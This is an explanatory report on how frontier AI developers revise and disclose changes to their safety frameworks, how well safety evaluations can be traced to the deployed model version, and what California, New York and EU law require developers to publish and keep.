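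Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines. Zhu writes that it redlined five of its seven revisions, but the paper's table lists eight revisions, so the correct figure is five of eight. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still has a redline for each revision from 3.1 to 3.4.

The biggest rewrite, from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026, has no redline comparing the two texts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic discussed "some of the thinking behind the changes" in a long post.

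In its post, Anthropic openly describes the main change but does not mention that it also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits into the Frontier Compliance Framework, but does not connect those plans to the framework in the post.

Zhu's coding of this revision is sometimes generous to Anthropic. Version 2.2 included the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights", and version 3.0 has no equivalent. Zhu counts the removal as announced because the post explains in general terms that Anthropic was replacing its strictest unilateral commitments, but a reader of the post would be unlikely to realize that this promise had been removed.

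Anthropic once set itself a higher standard. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, quotes a promise to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Taken literally, this would require something close to a redline for every revision. The promise was probably still in the policy in May 2025, when a company spokesperson quoted another sentence from the same paragraph.

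There may have been a practical reason to leave out a redline. In a redline of a complete rewrite, nearly all the old text would be struck through, and a reader would learn little that the two files did not already show. A list matching old commitments to new ones would be more useful for such a revision.

### Mostly weaker, and less clearly announced

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out, so the result doesn't depend on any single company.

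This figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that the developers also made, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting them lowers the share of weakenings from about three-quarters to about 48%. The new commitments do not necessarily make up for the many old ones that developers loosened.

A weaker commitment isn't always worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. The review also raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

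Zhu's more troubling result is that developers were less likely to tell readers about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs, although by small margins in some. Four of those pairs contain four strengthenings or fewer, so coding one change differently could alter the result.

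The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers were about as likely to point to a weakened commitment as to a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear how the weakened one had changed. DeepMind's "sharpened" definitions are an example.

The statistical test behind the strict result gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce such a gap, but this figure also needs caution because the test assumes that all the changes are independent. Zhu rejects that assumption when comparing narrative with itemised accounts, since one company writes one account for dozens of changes at once, and the same objection applies here.

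Zhu considers two explanations. People who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and miss individual commitments that changed within each theme. That would leave gaps, but it wouldn't obviously make the changelog favour good news. Alternatively, organisations may describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the writers may just be more interested in the new material.

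### Revisions without accounts, and an account without texts

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which contain 88 material changes. Zhu leaves them out of the silent revision rate because there is no account to measure. If they counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%.

Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. By June 2026, xAI had replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable risk. Someone who checks the Grok Code Fast 1 release against the June text will find neither the numerical limit nor a note from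 xAI that it used to exist.

In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework was "now available to the public", as California's new law required. The framework's changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 by the time Zhu collected the documents.

In the entry for March 2026, for example, Anthropic explains that it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". A reader cannot tell from this entry whether any tier became harder or easier to reach. Gallagher also objected that Anthropic had defined risk tiers in the compliance framework without attaching binding safeguards to them. To judge whether that was fair to the December 2025 version, a reader would need to find a copy elsewhere.

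The withdrawal is surprising because Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or changed, with the dates it set and removed each one. Perhaps the portal just shows the newest file and nobody decided to hide the others. Still, Gallagher points out that the compliance framework is legally binding and the scaling policy is voluntary, so Anthropic has kept a better public record of the promises that are harder to enforce.

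### How far to trust the figures

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the coding for all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one change. Language models also ran the later reliability checks, so the only human judgement in the study is Zhu's. Zhu wrote the coding rules too, and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic is one of the developers studied, which could bias the coding, although its strict rates of 56% and 67% do not suggest special treatment.

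The models agreed well on whether a change was material but poorly on whether the developer had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On a sample of fifty entries, two other Claude models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on materiality, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement.

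These disagreements had fairly little effect on the strict rate. It was 67% before Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries and 64% afterwards. In the sample of fifty, the other two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The lenient rate is much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% because the re-examination moved 80 entries from silent to partially announced.

The result also depends on what is counted. If a developer splits one promise into three and then alters all of them in one unannounced edit, that counts as three silent changes instead of one. When Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. It is safer to conclude that developers fail to clearly identify roughly half or more of their material changes than to rely on the exact figure of 64%.

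Some individual codes are also debatable. Zhu codes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause when it could not meet its own safety requirements as silently weakened in version 2.0, because the closest passage there allows interim measures instead. But version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances. If version 2.0 had the same clause, Anthropic narrowed the promise rather than replacing it.

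The study has a few small counting errors besides the one in its count of redlines. According to the text, two of the nine files replaced under an old label had material changes, but the table shows two material changes in one file, Meta's. The text's figures for retrieved documents also add up to 50, while the full list has 49. These errors don't affect the main findings, and readers can catch them because Zhu published the full tables.

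The study cannot show whether two-thirds is unusually high, because Zhu had no comparison group, such as privacy policies or clinical trial records. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) is a preliminary attempt to classify how internet platforms notify users of new terms. Work like this might eventually provide a comparison group.

### Scores, trackers and the ASL-4 dispute

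Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noticed the problem before Zhu measured it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and warned that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding.

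Each score applies to only one version of a framework. Six of the twelve developers have revised theirs since the scores were published in December 2025. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a policy that the company replaced two months later. Stelling and colleagues also note that an explicit limit on acceptable risk makes later weakening easier to spot. Readers can see that xAI removed its figure of one half, but what a developer counts as "acceptable" risk can change without any edit to the framework.

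The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a tracker called Watchtower that logs edits to their safety policies, including unannounced ones. The nonprofit also investigates whether companies followed the policies. For example, Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as highly capable at hacking in February 2026. Critics thought this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, while OpenAI considered the wording of its framework ambiguous. An auditor settling such a dispute later would need the exact wording in force at the time.

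The same group has since based a legal complaint on a framework's wording. It argues that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

The Watchtower tracker finds individual important edits, and Zhu's study estimates how common such edits are. Zhu notes that the tracker has no defined measure and no test of its reliability, but it can report a change within days, while people can still object.

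A dispute from May 2025 shows that it can be hard to establish what even a careful developer has disclosed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In its first framework, from 2023, the company had promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day of the release, reported that the current framework did not define ASL-4 and no longer contained the promise.

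An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its framework did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change its commitments at any time, saying that its board has to approve every revision in consultation with a separate trust. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", and that the 2025 framework had none for ASL-4.

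Obsolete also had to clarify its article. Anthropic's page of past versions did not highlight the change, but a redline linked from that page discussed it. One reader commented that Anthropic had recorded the change in the changelog at the back of version 2.1, where a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds replaced the old promise. Anthropic's web page entry for that version lists the new commitment as "adopted" but omits the promise it replaced.

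Zhu did not trace that revision, but counts a change as announced if the developer identified it anywhere in its published accounts. By that standard Anthropic may well have announced this one, but a journalist looking for it missed it at first. Zhu's rates reflect what a very diligent reader would find, so most people probably miss more changes. The spokesperson and the commenter seem to disagree about which revision ended the promise. Anyone can settle that by comparing versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, which Anthropic has kept online.

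People may call a change "quiet" even when the developer has disclosed it. In the comments on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements" about a week earlier, and another considered this the more serious retreat. They probably meant version 2.2, in which Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its ASL-3 security must withstand. Anthropic's page describes that change in two plain sentences and links to a redline, so the change was not silent in Zhu's sense. The company did call it "a minor revision", but readers can check that description against the redline.

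### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form readers can check against the text. California and the European Union already require developers to explain their revisions, but Zhu argues that developers can comply by giving only a general explanation. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have had to disclose that it had weakened its commitment on external access, and Microsoft would have had to disclose that it had halved the frequency of its reviews.

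Listing the changes seems to be a modest task. The largest revision in the study had 86 material changes, and the people who drafted the new text are best placed to list them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already has a section that groups changes to the scaling policy since the previous report under five topics. Listing changes to each commitment would take more care, but it might also reveal changes that the drafters had not intended.

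The harder problem is that developers would decide for themselves which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened a commitment. The answer is not always obvious, since 54 of the changes in the study made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A company could describe most of these changes as improvements without writing anything false.

Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. This seems hard to reconcile with the requirement to state whether each change made a commitment stronger or weaker, because Anthropic did not publish that information for two of the five changes in version 3.1. Zhu also warns that a developer could technically comply by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. Publishing both a list and a redline would work better, because readers could find the important changes in the list and use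 the redline to check for omissions.

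## Which model a safety evaluation describes: a 2026 scorecard of nine AI providers

An auditor could have every version of a system card and still not know whether any of them describes the model customers used. A provider can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters without changing the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects users and the provider does not disclose it. None of the nine providers in their study lets an outsider trace a response to the safety evaluation for the version of the model that produced it.

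### What can change behind a model's name

Most obviously, a provider may change the weights, either by training the model further or by quantizing it (storing the weights with less numerical precision so that the model costs less to run). Providers also make many changes that leave the weights alone, such as editing the system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the classifiers that block harmful requests, or the router that selects which model answers.

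OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain several examples. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time on two settings and, by mistake, on the "Extended" setting too. It restored the "Extended" setting 25 days later, on 4 February, and explained the mistake in that day's entry.

How long a model thinks can affect its safety. OpenAI generally treats its results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power per answer. But it tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computing could affect the risks.

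According to another entry, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model in June 2025, after less than a week, because its monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. People who used o4-mini that week may have been using a model that no system card described.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but the promise doesn't cover the router, safety classifiers or sampling logic around them. It warns that infrastructure updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Changes to safeguards can be larger, as when Anthropic replaced the silent safeguard on Fable 5.

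### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement dates and links between evaluations and models. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting companies, which serve models that others may have developed, on four further questions.

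One author scored the providers and recorded the web address, access date and exact passage behind each score, which produced more than 270 rows of evidence. When a provider's current documentation had changed or was insufficient, the researchers reconstructed its earlier state from Internet Archive captures made one, three, six and twelve months earlier. The other author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. They searched for counterexamples when every provider scored zero on a question.

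| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 of 9, and only partly |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
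| A route from a model's response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 of 9 |

Most of these providers publish detailed test results, so a lack of testing cannot explain the zeros. The zeros arise because the providers don't connect those results to the service. The gap also affects consumers, because none of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot runs it.

Anthropic is the only partial success. Since its Claude 4.6 models, each model name has referred to a single fixed snapshot, and the company states in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the worst case is sensible for judging risk, but those figures may not describe the model that customers used.

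The zero in the last row depends on how strictly one reads the question. The paper's written definition only requires that an outsider can match a response to the right evaluation using public information, and Anthropic seems to come close to that. In discussing the results, Abraham and Bucknall also expect the outsider to be able to verify that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones the company tested. No provider of a closed model could meet that standard just by writing a better system card.

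### GPT-5: three documents to identify one model

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 is extensive, but an auditor has to put several pages together to find out which model it describes.

1. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from 7 August, names no snapshot for either gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, or gpt-5-main, a faster model.
2. Software developers see different names in the API. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the alias gpt-5 and one snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07.
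3. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the company explains that GPT-5 in the API is the reasoning model from ChatGPT, and that the non-reasoning model is available as gpt-5-chat-latest.

gpt-5-thinking is very probably gpt-5-2025-08-07, the only candidate. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an auditor cannot determine which snapshot produced the results, which seems slightly too pessimistic in this case. Still, OpenAI may have run some tests on an earlier state of the model. An archive that saved only the card would also lose the pages that support this inference.

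The link is much weaker for gpt-5-main, because gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias without dated snapshots. *Feature Request*, a user post on OpenAI's forum, asks for a dated version so that published research would remain comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page says only that the model points to the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT", but ChatGPT has used more than one.

The 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model came eight days after the card. OpenAI's model release notes have an entry for the update of 3 October but none for 15 August, although the company may have announced that one elsewhere. OpenAI later published scores for both versions. Some of the tests have the same names as tests in the original card, including these four, which measure how often a model avoids unsafe answers when users try to trick it:

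| Type of request | gpt-5-main, in the card of 7 August | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| Violence | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.968 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.969 |

All four scores are slightly lower for the 15 August version than for gpt-5-main, though the differences may be noise. Since the card doesn't name a snapshot, an outsider can't be sure that the first two columns describe different models.

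The October update made a much larger difference on a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, raising the score from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI built this test around cases that its models handled badly, so ordinary users got poor answers less often than the first score suggests. But someone investigating a conversation from September 2025 would need to know that the 0.926 score was for a later version of GPT-5 Instant.

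The auditor would also have to establish which ChatGPT model answered, because a router chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model. According to the system card, OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users switching models. The same question might therefore have gone to different models in August and September, even if neither model had changed.

Outsiders also have limited time to repeat safety tests on a model. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after release. After that, the models won't be available through the standard API, although OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity.

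The labels have not improved much since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) refers to the model as gpt-5.4-thinking, again without a date.

### deepseek-chat: ten releases in nineteen months

An alias can move much faster than the documents about it. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists these models behind the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and December 2025:

| Date of release | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next one |
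|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

Some of these changes were large. The June 2024 release raised the model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 41.6% to 68.3%. A safety test of "deepseek-chat" from early June would have covered a considerably weaker model than the one customers had in July.

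DeepSeek disclosed all ten releases with dates, so they were not silent updates, but the log contains at least one apparent mistake. In the entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduces deepseek-reasoner as its new model R1, then tells developers that they can use this name to call V3.

The ten entries report gains in coding, mathematics and following instructions but no safety results, which is a harder problem. DeepSeek and Mistral are the two providers for which Abraham and Bucknall found no quantitative safety metrics. An auditor could identify a DeepSeek model exactly and still have no safety evaluation to connect it to.

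DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at a V4 model in April 2026 and announced that it would retire the name in July. The V4 model's own name, deepseek-v4-flash, has also referred to different models. DeepSeek put a retrained model behind it on 31 July and began routing requests for it to V4.1-Flash on 10 September. A test of "deepseek-v4-flash" from mid-September therefore covers V4.1-Flash, though a reader would reasonably assume that it covers V4.

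### Hosting companies and Replicate's hashes

Customers can also get the same model from different companies, and it may behave differently depending on which one serves it. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but Groq does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. An auditor therefore needs to know both the model's name and the company that served it.

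Abraham and Bucknall's best evidence that providers could do better is Replicate, which hosts mostly open models. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents, and customers can still call old versions by their hashes. If an evaluator records the hash when running a test, a later auditor can request that version instead of whichever version the model's name now points to.

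A version on Replicate covers more than the weights. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, fixing a bug or updating a software dependency also produces a new version, because either can affect behaviour. Replicate's *Git commit and tag for model versions* (2023) explains that the packaged model can also include a reference to the exact source code that produced it. This is close to what an auditor of a safety evaluation would want.

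Replicate can fix a model's version exactly, but its most convenient service, *Official models*, is an exception. It covers more than 100 popular models that the company maintains itself and customers call without specifying a version. Replicate promises a stable interface for these models but also keeps them "up to date with the latest version of the model", so a model can change under the same name.

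A hash is easiest to check when the weights are public. Anyone can download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the one in an evaluation report, then run the model and repeat the tests. They do not need the developer's cooperation, and the check still works after the developer has retired the model.

When customers use a closed model, each answer comes with a model name supplied by the provider, and they have no file to check it against. If OpenAI published a hash of GPT-5's weights, outsiders could not recompute it, but a regulator with access to the company's systems could later use it to check whether the stored weights matched. Replicate's customers are partly in the same position when they can't download what they are running, because they rely on Replicate to serve the version they asked for.

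Even when users know exactly which model they have, it may not have been tested properly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Nearly all had a model card, but only 75% of the models had safety-specific fields. The safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested for it.

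### How far to trust the scorecard

The scorecard measures only what providers disclose, so a company with excellent internal records of which snapshot it tested would still score zero if outsiders could not see them. Measuring disclosure is reasonable for a study of public accountability, but a low score is not evidence of careless testing. Meta has the lowest total, 8 points out of 37, and access to its API was restricted for part of the study.

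One person also scored all the providers. The second author audited the evidence but did not score independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two scorers would agree. The simple findings, such as whether a card names a snapshot, are probably reliable. The finding on benchmarking is more debatable, because Abraham and Bucknall count six providers as restricting independent benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five have clauses against building competing products, and might or might not enforce them against an auditor.

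The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the nine providers document changes to the behaviour of existing models. The text gives four, but the code in the same sentence gives three. Either way, fewer than half do, although eight keep some kind of changelog.

The total scores are less informative than the individual answers. OpenAI has the highest total, 23 points, although its GPT-5 card does not name the snapshot. Among the hosts, Replicate scores three out of four, the same as five others, so its total does not reflect the feature that Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest they found.

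### What an archive can record about the model

An archive can make the link between a card and a model much stronger by saving a few extra facts with the card:

- **Snapshot name:** the exact name in the API, the company that served the model, and the date.
- **System prompt version:** a label for the instructions that were in force during the tests, and another for those in force at release.
- **Safeguard configuration:** which classifiers and routing rules were active, and whether the developer switched any of them off for testing.
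- **Settings:** the thinking time and, for open models, the numerical precision.

Only the developer can supply most of this. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log every change to components such as system prompts, classifiers and routers within a fixed period. A dated label would show that something had changed without revealing the contents. That would address a fair objection companies could raise, that details of their classifiers would help people evade them. The user who asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot likewise accepted that the system prompt could stay private if the model's behaviour stayed fixed.

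Outsiders can add some evidence by sending a model the same questions every week and saving the answers. A marked shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed, even if the provider had announced nothing. It would not show whether the cause was the weights, a filter or the system prompt, and a provider could tune its model to questions it knew about. Such testing also carries some legal risk. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and benchmarking was reportedly among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

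None of these records can prove that a closed model's servers were running the version the developer stated. If OpenAI had written "gpt-5-2025-08-07" in its system card, an archived copy would show that the company was making that claim when the copy was saved. Testing the claim would require access to the company's deployment logs and stored weights.

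## What California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish and keep

California's law on AI safety disclosures took effect on 1 January 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since 2 August, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three make developers disclose more about new models, but they do much less to help people read old disclosures. Neither state requires developers to keep replaced documents online. The EU's rules on earlier versions are mainly for regulators and don't give the public a right to see anything.

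### California: five years, but only for redacted text

California's law, usually called SB 53, is reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

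A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. The basic report is short and includes the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

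The required contents do not include a snapshot name, so a developer could comply with a card that leaves auditors unsure which model the developer tested, as OpenAI's GPT-5 card did. The release date helps only if the developer didn't change the model afterwards.

A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. SB 53 does not define this phrase, but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. For example, whether Anthropic owed the public a new report when it replaced Fable 5's silent safeguard in June 2026 depends partly on Anthropic's own criteria at the time. Those criteria were presumably in version 1.2 of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has since been withdrawn.

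Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they have 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. Version 1.2 of Anthropic's framework is dated 8 June, the day before the Fable 5 release. If Anthropic adopted the changes that day and they were material, the rule would have allowed it to wait until 8 July to publish them. A customer who read the public framework on release day could then have seen a version that Anthropic was no longer using.

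A justification explains why a company changed its framework, but not necessarily what it changed, and Zhu's study suggests that developers' explanations leave many changes out. SB 53 also doesn't define "material" or require a version number or date on the document. If the law had applied in March 2025, Meta would probably have had to justify its rewritten framework, but it could still have reused the version 1.1 label.

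SB 53's only rule on keeping these documents applies to redactions. Developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The law doesn't specify when the five years begin. They would most naturally run from the date of publication or redaction, but a developer with several versions of a document might count differently.

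Oddly, this means that a company must keep an appendix if it redacts it, but doesn't have to keep anything if it publishes everything. Perhaps the legislators assumed that published text would stay available, but the history of these documents so far suggests that this was too optimistic.

The duty to "publish" a document could be read as including a duty to keep it online. I think this reading works fairly well for the current framework, because a large developer must always have one that applies to its models. It is weaker for a transparency report, which the developer must publish at or before deployment but need not keep online for any set period. It hardly works at all for a framework that the developer has replaced. Anthropic's withdrawal of three versions of its compliance framework, which it published to comply with SB 53, therefore seems lawful under that law.

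California doesn't require developers to send the state their frameworks or transparency reports, so a records request in 2031 would find an old framework only if an official had happened to save it. Large developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

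The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report would not face a fine under it.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would need the original statement and good evidence of its date. If the developer had since edited the web page, the state might have to rely on an outside archive's copy or on whatever the developer produced during the case.

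### New York: a stronger rule, repealed in March 2026

New York originally passed a much better rule. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their "safety and security protocol" (roughly what developers call a safety framework). They had to keep this copy, including "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

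Linking the period to deployment makes sense because people can keep using a model long after its release. If a company launched a model in 2026 and retired it in 2030, it would have had to keep the record until 2035. A fixed five-year period from publication would end in 2031, only a year after the model's retirement.

Developers also had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for the same period. To meet that standard, they would probably have had to record which snapshot they tested.

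The original act would also have required developers to send the published version of the protocol, with appropriate redactions, to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. Developers would have had to do the same after every material modification, so the two offices would have built up a series of versions. The Attorney General could also have requested access to a fuller text, with only the redactions that federal law required.

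The act still gave outsiders no explicit right to old versions and did not require developers to keep them online. But it did not exempt the state's copies from New York's public records law, so a researcher could have requested them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced all of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought the act more in line with California's law. The amended text, available from the New York State Senate, shares California's definitions of frontier and large frontier developers, nearly all of its framework topics, and its 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a material modification. It also has California's retention rule, which requires developers to keep the information they redact for five years and does not mention earlier versions.

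The amendment also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York remains stricter than California about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, but those reports are secret as well.

None of the amended act's publication duties apply yet. The codified law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), sets 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the whole article. The state has already started to prepare. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that a new state office, DIGIT, opened a registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

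New York's amended text requires a large developer to register by filing a statement with its business names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years or when the information materially changes. These filings will show who owned a company in 2027, for example, but they will not create an archive of frameworks, so the state may not have a dated record of what the company had promised about safety.

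The act also leaves out most hosting companies that can affect how a model behaves. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. The act therefore does not require such a host to publish a report when it changes its content filters.

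However, New York could fix the retention rule fairly easily. The amended act lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". If the office required developers to send it every version, the state would again have a series of copies outside the developers' control.

Those copies might be available to the public. The act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the public records law but does not list frameworks as exempt. A developer could object that an unredacted framework contained trade secrets, but that would be hard to argue about text it had already published. The office could avoid the question by posting the public versions itself.

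New York legislators have proposed a second law. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would require state-licensed examiners to independently assess developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including companies that have not yet released a product. The examiners could provide useful evidence of what a developer had in place on a given date if they recorded which versions of its documents they had read.

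### The European Union: longer retention, mostly for regulators

The EU's AI Act is binding, but companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Its *Code of Practice* (2025) has a chapter on transparency for providers of general-purpose models, and a stricter one on safety and security for models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models covered by the stricter chapter.

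Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. The Code's retention periods are therefore commitments by its signatories, so an auditor would need to check whether a developer had signed the relevant chapter.

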